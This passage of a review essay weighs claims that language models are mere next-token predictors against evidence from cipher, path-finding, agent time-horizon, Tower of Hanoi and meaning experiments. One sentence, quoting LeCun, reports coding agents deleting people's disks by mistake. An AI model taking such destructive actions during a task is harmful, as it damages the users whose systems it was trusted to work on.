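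OpenAI's blog post about the paper compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained from 1 percent. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained from the rest. Both models output probabilities for the next token, so "it's just a predictor" can't explain why one made nearly three times as many errors as the other. The pretraining objective explains why a base model guesses, but what developers reward after pretraining has a large effect on whether a chatbot guesses.

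As with the ciphers, little in this argument depends on predicting one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues say that it applies to any system that fits the probabilities of its training text, and they assume nothing about transformers. People who attribute hallucinations to the token-by-token method are therefore mistaken, since in this argument they result from fitting those probabilities.

### Training on true prefixes and generating from one's own

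One experiment does isolate a fault of next-token training. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task in which several arms lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the links between points in random order, then gives the centre and the end of one arm. The model must write the path between them.

Suppose that the centre is 7 and there are three arms, 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0. The task is to find the path from the centre to the goal, 8, so the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Only the first step is hard, because 7 links to 2, 5 and 3, and after that there is only one way to continue along the arm. A person would find the first step by working backwards from the goal, from 8 to 1 to 5 to 7.

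During training, the input includes the true path up to each position. When the model has to predict the 1, the input already contains the 5, so it can find the link that leads on from 5 without using the goal. The same shortcut works for the 8. The model soon learns it, and after that only the first step trains it to work backwards from the goal. A single token gives too little guidance for the model to learn a method that needs several steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that their models chose the first step at random and then followed the chosen arm correctly. With three arms, such a model is right a third of the time. This happened with both a transformer and a network of a different design, on new graphs of the same kind and size as those in training.

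In the path-finding task, the model goes wrong at the first step because training never taught it how to choose that step, so a better way of picking tokens from its output would not help. This differs from the fault critics often describe, in which errors build up during generation. A model with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Some people argue from this calculation that language models have permanent limits.

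Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this diagnosis by changing the training in two ways. In one experiment, they reversed the answers so that the model wrote the path from the goal to the centre. Each step then followed from the one before, and the models learned the task. In another, they kept the original order but replaced the true path in the input with a meaningless filler token. This removed the shortcut, and the models solved some of the graphs on which ordinary training had failed. In both cases the model could still write one token at a time, so the fault came from what it saw during training.

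It is less clear how much this matters for large models. The researchers built the task so that the shortcut would work perfectly everywhere except at one token, and ordinary text rarely has that structure. The experiments on rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that a model can choose the last word of a line before writing the rest, so models trained on text do sometimes learn to look ahead. The path-finding results show that a network trained on next-token prediction won't always learn whatever would lower its loss, but they don't show that such a network never learns to plan.

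### What a failure shows about an ability

Deflationists often argue from failures like these that a model lacks some general ability. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. In their account, a model that has a general ability should do well on any task for which that ability is enough. If it fails on one such task, we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes. This reasoning works for a student who does well only on one tutor's arithmetic tests.

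The usual reply relies on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, the underlying knowledge or ability, and performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. An accountant who adds a column wrongly because the phone rang still knows how to add. Grzankowski and colleagues think something similar can happen in a language model. In their example, many chatbots miscounted the occurrences of the letter "r" in "strawberry". The tokenizer might cut the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the separate letters. They compare the error to a limitation of eyesight and say we can learn little from it about the model's ability to reason.

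This is partly right, but the spelling test in *Embers of Autoregression* counts against the comparison with eyesight. GPT-4 could write out the letters of almost any single-token word, so it had the information in some form. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that when Llama, Qwen and Gemma models counted letters, their early layers often represented the letters quite well, but their later layers failed to use them. A better comparison might be someone who can spell a word aloud but miscounts its letters when answering at once. Dai and Fan found something similar with their identical items. Past the length at which six open models lost count, the early layers still carried a rough signal of the number of items, but the signal in the last layer was reversed.

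Many models in this state have the competence to count, if competence means only that the information is somewhere in the network. But a critic can reasonably object that this makes the claim of competence untestable, since one can always suppose that a hidden ability failed to show itself. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to name what interfered and predict that the model will succeed without it. For letter counting, one can ask the model to write the word with a space between the letters and then count. If it now succeeds on words it previously got wrong, splitting words into tokens caused much of the trouble, but if it still fails, the competence becomes harder to believe in.

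Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that people make systematic errors even when they have the relevant ability. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah. People also judge a combination of two claims to be more probable than one of the claims alone when the combination fits a familiar picture. Psychologists attribute such errors to shortcuts rather than to an inability to reason about probability.

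Language models make an error similar to the Moses illusion. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. One commentator called this "pure regurgitation", while Grzankowski and colleagues think it resembles the human error. The account in *Embers of Autoregression* would also predict it, since the familiar answer is very probable text and the altered detail is too weak to outweigh it. Training can explain the error even if it resembles the human one, because people also learn from what they encounter often.

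*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) supports the comparison for everyday reasoning about causes. The researchers gave the same questions to 142 people and 46 language models. People answered 71 percent correctly on average, and small changes in wording caused both people and models to make errors. The models' preference for the right answer helped predict which questions people would get right, even after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't show that a system can't reason about causes, unless we also conclude that people can't.

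But the comparison with people has limits. We excuse the Moses error because people correct it when told to look again, and because we have plenty of other evidence that they can read. We need similar evidence to excuse a model's errors. Some of those errors also don't look human. A person who can decode four messages in five with a shift of 1 would probably not fail on almost all of them with a shift of 2.

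Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks how general the ability is supposed to be. Grzankowski and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for the deflationist, who has to say which departures from human performance matter and how different a new question must be from those in the training text. But answering the question also lets the critic state a conclusion that the evidence supports. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of 100 messages correctly at one shift and 2 percent of 100 at another. This contrast is good evidence that, with a plain prompt, it had no general method for shift ciphers, and equally good evidence that it could decode some of them. A single wrong answer would have shown very little, since a model that is right 82 percent of the time still gets almost one message in five wrong.

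### When "it is a predictor" explains something

Grzankowski and colleagues are right that "it predicts the next token" is uninformative by itself, but their complaint doesn't apply to the research on ciphers, reversed facts, birthdays and paths. In each case researchers added specifics, such as which tasks are common on the web or what input the model receives at each step of training. They could then say which of two similar tasks a model would do worse on, whereas someone who assumed the model had a general ability would have expected no difference.

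Calling a language model a predictor explains a result if it identifies a feature of training from which one could have predicted the result beforehand, including a contrast that rival explanations don't predict. The explanation is stronger if changing that feature changes the result. The description only relabels the result if it would have fitted the opposite result just as well.

| Failure | Feature of training that predicts it | Contrast it predicts | What reduces it |
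|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher into the wrong but likelier text | Fitting the probabilities of ordinary text | Likely answers are easier than unlikely ones | Training on reasoning, which leaves some of the effect |
| Failing to reverse a fact | Text in one direction only | The original order works and the reverse fails | Training in both directions |
| Inventing a birthday | Fitting text about facts that have no pattern | Rare facts fare worse than common ones | Rewarding "I don't know", or letting the model search |
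| Choosing the wrong first step on a path | True earlier steps in the input | The first step is random and later ones are right | Reversing the path or hiding the earlier steps |
| Losing count of identical items | None established | None for where the limit falls | Not reasoning, in the median model |

In the last row, "it's a predictor" accounts for the round numbers among the wrong answers but only relabels the limit.

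The test also applies to the system that people use. Lin criticises a journal policy warning that language models can produce "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" text. The warning is true of a model that answers from memory, but it doesn't help an editor distinguish that model's output from the output of a system that looked up each claim. Lin would have the editor ask about the prompts, settings and tools, and how the result was checked against primary sources.

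Explanations of successes have to meet the same standard. If a model decodes a message written in a shift cipher with a shift of 2, a critic may say that it only predicted the likely letters. To explain the success, the critic would have to add a testable claim, such as that the model succeeded because the message was likely text and will therefore fail if the words are shuffled.

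## Limits on capability inferred from next-token prediction

Critics also conclude from next-token prediction that language models cannot do whole kinds of work. Gleb Lisikh, in an opinion piece for the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, writes that language models "cannot deduce because their architecture doesn't implement logical inference" and that making them bigger will not help. Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, points out that a deployed model is a fixed network and infers that it "doesn't plot or plan or learn". He is right that the weights no longer change, but a fixed network can still compute a plan, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it chose a rhyme before writing the line.

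Neither writer gives a task length or error rate at which the limit should appear, but Yann LeCun's argument includes a formula that we can compare with results.

### LeCun's compounding errors

LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he says that every token a model produces has some probability of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. Call this probability $e$. If the errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

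$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

For an error rate of 1 percent per token and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives a probability of about 0.004 percent that every token is correct. LeCun used the same formula in a talk at New York University in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he described the problem on his slides as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

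The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists them: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions when 1 percent of tokens introduce an error on average.

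| What happens to errors | Correct after 1,000 tokens | Correct after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, never repaired | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| Independent, nine in ten repaired | 37% | 0.005% |
| All repaired eventually, after 10 tokens on average | 91% | 91% |
| Concentrated in half of all answers, at 2% per token | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, "correct" means the text is on track at that point, even if it went wrong earlier. Miranda proposes this kind of model as the alternative to LeCun's formula, with a checking program that helps the system recover.

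The second row supports LeCun in one respect. If some fixed share of errors is permanent, a long enough text will almost certainly contain one. But LeCun accepts that training can lower the error rate, and his formula doesn't determine how far. To have an even chance of producing 100,000 tokens without a permanent error, a model must make no more than about seven such errors per million tokens. That is a demanding standard, but the formula gives no reason to think models can't reach it.

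The error rate is also unlikely to be the same for every token, since a misplaced comma rarely ruins a proof. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a small number of "key tokens" carry most of the risk. The chance of success then falls more slowly than exponentially only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer, which the paper assumes. If every page of a proof contained as many key tokens as the page before, the chance of success would still fall exponentially.

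The best support for LeCun's argument comes from pretraining, where the model is never trained on its own mistakes and the text seldom shows a writer catching and correcting one. If a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that a player has lost the queen, it may continue as if this were true. One error then makes others more likely, which is worse for the model than if errors were independent.

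*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still claims that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". The wrong token stays in the text, but a model that reasons in writing can correct the error later. The probability of error can therefore go down as well as up, as *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* objects. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) also counts self-correction among the abilities of reasoning models. Reinforcement learning makes self-correction more likely because it trains a model on its own text, including its mistakes. The assumption that a model cannot recover from an error therefore fits base models better than the models people now use.

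When Fridman suggested that the truth might pull a model back on course, LeCun answered with a different argument. He said that training covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so a model will fail on the rest and "ends up being a giant lookup table". The fraction is tiny, but that is why a model can't be a lookup table, as the earlier count of possible contexts showed.

### Ord's half-life for agents

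The philosopher Toby Ord put the argument in a testable form, using data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports how long people took to complete 170 tasks, mostly in software, and how AI agents performed on the same tasks. It gives an estimate of each agent's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time.

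*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant hazard rate fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve. With a constant hazard rate, the agent has the same chance of failing at each minute of a task, counted in the time a human would take. This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a task has a 25 percent chance of completing one twice as long.

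Ord's model also predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model in the study, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them can ruin the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

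Ord did not conclude that long tasks are out of reach, however. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months, which in his model means that the hazard rate halved over the same period. Each agent's success rate can therefore decline exponentially with task length even as newer agents complete longer tasks.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter, $k$:

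$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{(t/T)^k},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task and $T$ the 50 percent horizon. If $k$ is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If $k$ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that $k$ was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent and a person with the same 50 percent horizon.

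| Length of task | Constant rate ($k$ = 1) | AI agents ($k$ = 0.6) | People ($k$ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

If this is right, agents do better on very long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts, and worse on short ones. People's performance holds up better than agents' as tasks get longer, perhaps because people correct more of their mistakes.

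But the curve may not show what happens during a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of eight hours. At a length of eight hours, the agent almost never completes the harder kind and completes the easier kind half the time, so its average success rate is 25 percent. A constant rate would predict 6 percent at 16 hours, but the true average is 12.5 percent because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that constant risks that differ between tasks could produce any curve of Ord's type with $k$ below 1. The same curve could also arise if the risk rose during every task.

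Zhao instead looks at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs as often as it succeeds once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If the risk falls during a task, requiring two successes should lower the success rate more than doubling the length does, and if the risk rises, it should lower it less. In METR's data, requiring two successes from the most capable models typically lowered the success rate only as much as making the task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Zhao found no clear sign of falling risk for any model, and some evidence of rising risk for the five best models in the older of METR's two data releases. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

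This is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the derivation, and its assumptions can't be verified from the data. Zhao also can't tell whether errors compound within a task or whether longer tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Nobody yet knows whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works, so the data establish neither LeCun's exponential decline nor Ord's gentler one.

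### What a transformer can compute before it writes

LeCun also told Fridman that reasoning in language models is "very, very primitive" because the network performs the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. This argument doesn't depend on errors. Computer scientists have proved theorems about this limit on computation.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so although each layer can do many calculations in parallel, only a fixed number can happen in sequence before the model produces a token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in one pass, a transformer with realistic limits on its numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed however long the input is. The class includes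 addition and sorting, but most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that it excludes some simple problems that seem to need many steps in sequence.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and each instruction in a list rearranges the cups. If the theorists are right, no single transformer can work out the ball's final position in one pass for lists of every length. But if the model can write down the ball's position after each instruction, every step is easy, because the new position depends only on the previous position and one instruction.

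Merrill and Sabharwal proved a general version of this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of written steps can grow as some power of the input's length, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps that also grows as some power of the input's length. Kempt and Lavie cite this work as establishing that written steps enlarge the class of solvable problems. That conclusion depends on the belief about TC⁰, which is unproved, though few theorists doubt it.

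A model that could solve a problem with the right weights may still never learn those weights. Eran Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, as long as its training text spells out the intermediate steps.

We can't infer from these theorems what a particular model can do in practice. The limit on a single pass concerns inputs of unlimited length. A model could combine the cup instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, handling about a million instructions in 20 rounds. In principle, a large transformer has enough layers for that. The positive results don't guarantee that a model will learn such tasks, because real training text leaves out most intermediate steps and the existence of suitable weights doesn't mean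 that training will find them.

The limit also has little to do with next-token prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that such results show that some tokens need more computation, not that learning from left to right causes the limit. A transformer of the same design trained on a different objective would have the same limit.

LeCun was right that a model's total computation is proportional to the number of tokens it writes. Reasoning models use this by writing more when a problem is harder. He told Fridman that many systems would soon plan their answers before giving them, but that their design would be "extremely different" from that of current language models. OpenAI released o1 later that year, and it still wrote one token at a time. LeCun may well be right that searching through many candidate texts is wasteful, but such a search can still find the answer.

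### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that written reasoning breaks down on harder problems. They tested models on puzzles they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

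The Apple team compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that answered without long reasoning. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did clearly better, and on large ones both kinds failed completely. Near the size where they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

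*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude partly as a joke, raised some serious objections. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens per move the list would be longer than the models could write. The Apple team had also marked the models as failing river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the moves for a large tower, they wrote one that worked.

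The length limit doesn't explain all the failures, because the models also failed with ten discs, which need only about 10,000 tokens. Compounding errors may explain some of these failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently, would complete all 1,023 moves only 36 percent of the time. But in the Apple experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle whose solution takes 11. No constant error rate per move fits both results. The Apple team suggested that the model had seen few such river crossings in training, which agrees with the evidence that models do worse on rare tasks.

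Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, described a system that did solve the tower with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers supplied the strategy and had the model choose one move at a time in separate short runs, with several runs voting on each move. If three runs are each wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. The experiment provides little evidence about whether models can devise a strategy, but it shows that small errors need not add up over a million steps.

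### The record since 2023

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a 50 percent horizon of 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record, puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, but 16 hours is already about 270 times as long as GPT-4's horizon.

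Language models also score highly on problems that need long chains of deduction. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test by the research institute Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43.

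The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. But if Tier 4 had errors at about that rate, and each had deprived the earlier model of a correct answer, they would account for less than half of the increase. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch withholds some. Even so, the claim that these systems can't deduce is hard to reconcile with scores like this. Anyone who still makes it must explain how a system gets such answers without deduction, or define deduction so that the answers aren't evidence of it.

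These results come from systems with extensive added training, and METR's agents also use tools. They therefore don't refute the claim that prediction alone cannot do long or difficult work, if "prediction alone" means a base model that has only learned to continue text and writes its answer in one go. The evidence on that claim is mixed. Base models sometimes solve hard competition problems, but not reliably, and they can't be trusted to complete a day's worth of programming.

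A separate claim is that systems built on prediction cannot do such work, and the record in software and mathematics is strong evidence against it. The network inside these systems still produces a distribution over the next token, so writing one token at a time does not make the work impossible. A claim about what these systems can do also has to include their tools, even if Lisikh is right that external tools "do not fix the underlying architecture".

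### What the sceptics can still defend

LeCun now limits his claim in a similar way. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him saying that language models are "becoming really good at generating code" but will not lead to human-level intelligence. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul that October that the method excels at tasks with predictable sequences, such as programming and mathematics, but that most real-world information is far less predictable than language. He mentioned that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere.

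Reliability is probably the sceptics' best point. A 50 percent horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter, and they had too little data to measure 95 percent horizons with confidence. Ord calls the 99 percent horizon "deeply uncertain", because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20. Many jobs need at least that level of reliability. But Kwa and colleagues also found that 80 percent horizons doubled every 204 days, about as fast as 50 percent horizons, which doubled every 207. So, at least up to 80 percent, higher reliability seems to be delayed rather than capped.

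Tasks without checkable answers are a further difficulty. METR scores all its tasks automatically, and FrontierMath's answers are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so these tests measure agents on the kind of task their training suits best. When Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed runs, they found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than an old version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to. A high score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would negotiate or judge a business plan.

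LeCun argues that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions. In an interview reported in 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, he says that a model using chain of thought compares texts by how much each sounds like a good plan, not by what would happen if someone carried it out. He gives the example that many models, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, recommend walking because it is close, although the car has to get there too. He adds that coding agents have deleted people's disks by mistake, even though programming is one of the areas where language models are most reliable because people can check the code afterwards.

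The car-wash example shows a real weakness in the models that fail it, but it doesn't show that the weakness comes from predicting tokens. Failing to solve a cipher didn't show that either, for the same reason. To show it, a critic would have to vary the question and find that models fail whenever the answer depends on a physical consequence that text seldom mentions, and that more training on such cases doesn't help.

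The sceptics are also right that much of the capability comes from tools and added training, so pretraining on more text may not be enough. This also limits how widely the results apply, since someone has to build the checking programs and training tasks for each new area. LeCun regards search, tool calls and similar additions as external patches that don't change how a model learns. If he is right, progress should slow where developers can't provide such help, and an architecture like the one he proposes should overtake language models there. He predicts in the same interview that by early 2027 the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone. This prediction is easier to test than most in this debate because it has a date, although "obvious to everyone" will be hard to measure.

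## Meaning, understanding and reports of experience

A system's abilities do not settle every question about it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. An artist could have drawn the same line, but the ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw him, so Putnam denied that the line by itself represents anyone. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the ant to a language model in arguments that deny models understanding because of how developers trained them. A critic who argues this way doesn't need to find a task that the model fails. A system's history might also affect whether its words mean anything and whether we should believe what it writes about its own feelings.

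### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument of this kind about meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. The relation contains the pair $(e, i)$ if someone can use expression $e$ to convey intent $i$. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Knowing the dictionary meaning is only part of this. A photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants a hand inside the coat flap, and the listener has to work that out from the situation.

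In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so O sends that. A accepts the reply because she supplies its meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help because it can't connect the words to anything in the world.

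Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text can teach meaning to a learner that has only text, because text contains only one side of the relation between linguistic form and communicative intent. They add two simpler cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, it trains on English text and an unconnected set of photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair, and say that this is their point, because the training data lacks what the tasks require. They also cite research on children, including a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

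Bender and Koller's argument includes a prediction that O's replies would sooner or later diverge from those of someone who understood English. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice when asked the same question. O had read only two people's messages, whereas a chatbot's training text includes survival guides, so the comparison isn't quite fair to O. But Bender and Koller held that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies. A model that can generalise to new messages doesn't have to memorise all those pairs.

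Without the prediction, the argument is that even perfect replies would lack meaning. This depends on whether meaning is a link to something outside language, whether a learner could infer that link from text, and whether today's models learn only from text.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that words get their meaning mainly from the things they refer to. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. They also understand "postage stamp", and would accept as a stamp a piece of clear glass, an electronic tag inside the envelope, or a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. Nobody learned the word by inspecting all of these. All of them share a role, in that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

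According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies largely in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. If so, a network whose internal states stand in the right relations to each other has an important part of the meaning. Researchers can't determine from the training objective whether a network has such states, so they need to examine the states themselves. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space, and other work in which models could match words to the things they refer to after a few examples.

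They don't claim that such a model has everything a person has. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, and they count this as a gap in its concept, like that of someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O. The word "water" already meant something before chemists discovered this, and the discovery enriched that meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill's examples are a weaker objection to Bender and Koller than they seem, because the definition in terms of intents allows for intents about things that aren't physical objects, such as bank accounts, file systems and purely hypothetical worlds. To answer the octopus argument, Piantadosi and Hill also need text to reveal the concepts its writers had in mind. They point out that one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and that human concepts produced text in a similar way. Like Sutskever's claim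 that text is a projection of the world, this makes it plausible that a learner could recover the concepts, but it doesn't show that a particular network has done so. Piantadosi and Hill accept that whether one has is an empirical question.

Relations between words also leave out part of what words mean. From text, a learner can find out that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand, and that the heart lies slightly to the left. All these sentences would still be true in a mirror image of our world where people swapped the two words. The learner could reason correctly about left and right without being able to tell which is which, until someone showed it a right hand. This seems to be what the octopus lacks, but it is much less than a lack of all meaning.

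Another reply is that a speaker can refer to a thing without personal contact with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen, who point out that we can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community with a history of using his name. They argue that language models may inherit reference in much the same way, because they learn from that community's text. A critic can answer that a person who says "Peano" intends to use the name as others do, and that whether a model intends anything is the point in dispute. In a 2022 survey cited in the same paper, about half of the language researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

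### What no learner can get from form

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, tested the octopus argument mathematically. They note that text contains clues to its own meaning. If a programmer sets x to 3 and then writes a check that x equals 3, a reader can learn something about what the first line does. They therefore consider a learner that can find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and ask whether it can build representations that match whenever the expressions' values match.

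A learner can identify which expressions are equal if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, and files each expression under the first string that has the same value. Both "2+6" and "5+3" are filed under "8", which identifies them as equal even though the learner has never counted eight things.

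If an expression's value can change with context, the learner may fail. Suppose a language contains a secret number $m$, which may be infinite, and programs that test whether some number $n$ is less than $m$. The learner asks whether "n is less than m" has the same value as "true" when $n$ is 10, then 1,000, then 1,000,000, and the answer is always yes. The two expressions always agree if $m$ is infinite, but they disagree at the next number if $m$ is 1,000,001. After any finite number of yes answers, the learner still can't tell whether $m$ is infinite or just larger than every number tested.

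The proof is sound, but its standard is very demanding because it allows the learner no errors and sets no upper limit on $n$. If $n$ never exceeded a million, the learner could halve the range with each question and find what it needs in about 20 questions. A person given only the same answers would also fail if $n$ had no limit. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these languages to be harder to learn in this way than code.

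Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how often anyone could recover a speaker's meaning from the words alone. Let $M$ now stand for the intended meaning, $U$ for the utterance and $C$ for the context. Then

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, for someone who has only the words. The terms on the right are the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the context, and the amount that the context removes. Suppose a builder's shout of "Slab!" is equally likely to mean "bring me one" or "take that one away". The word alone leaves one bit of uncertainty, and context removes all of it if the situation always makes clear which he means. A listener who has only the word will guess right half the time, no matter how much text it has studied.

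Cheng and Cotterell tested their bound on about 905,000 lines of subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun if the situation makes it obvious, so a line meaning "Do you have chewing gum?" may not contain "you". About 20 percent of the lines had a dropped pronoun. They calculated that even a perfect reader could name the right pronoun for at most about 93 percent of all the lines. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if the line contained one and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85 percent, and six models with between 2 and 14 billion weights did little better. This implies that when the pronoun was missing, the rule was right about a quarter of the time, and a perfect reader could have been right only about two-thirds of the time.

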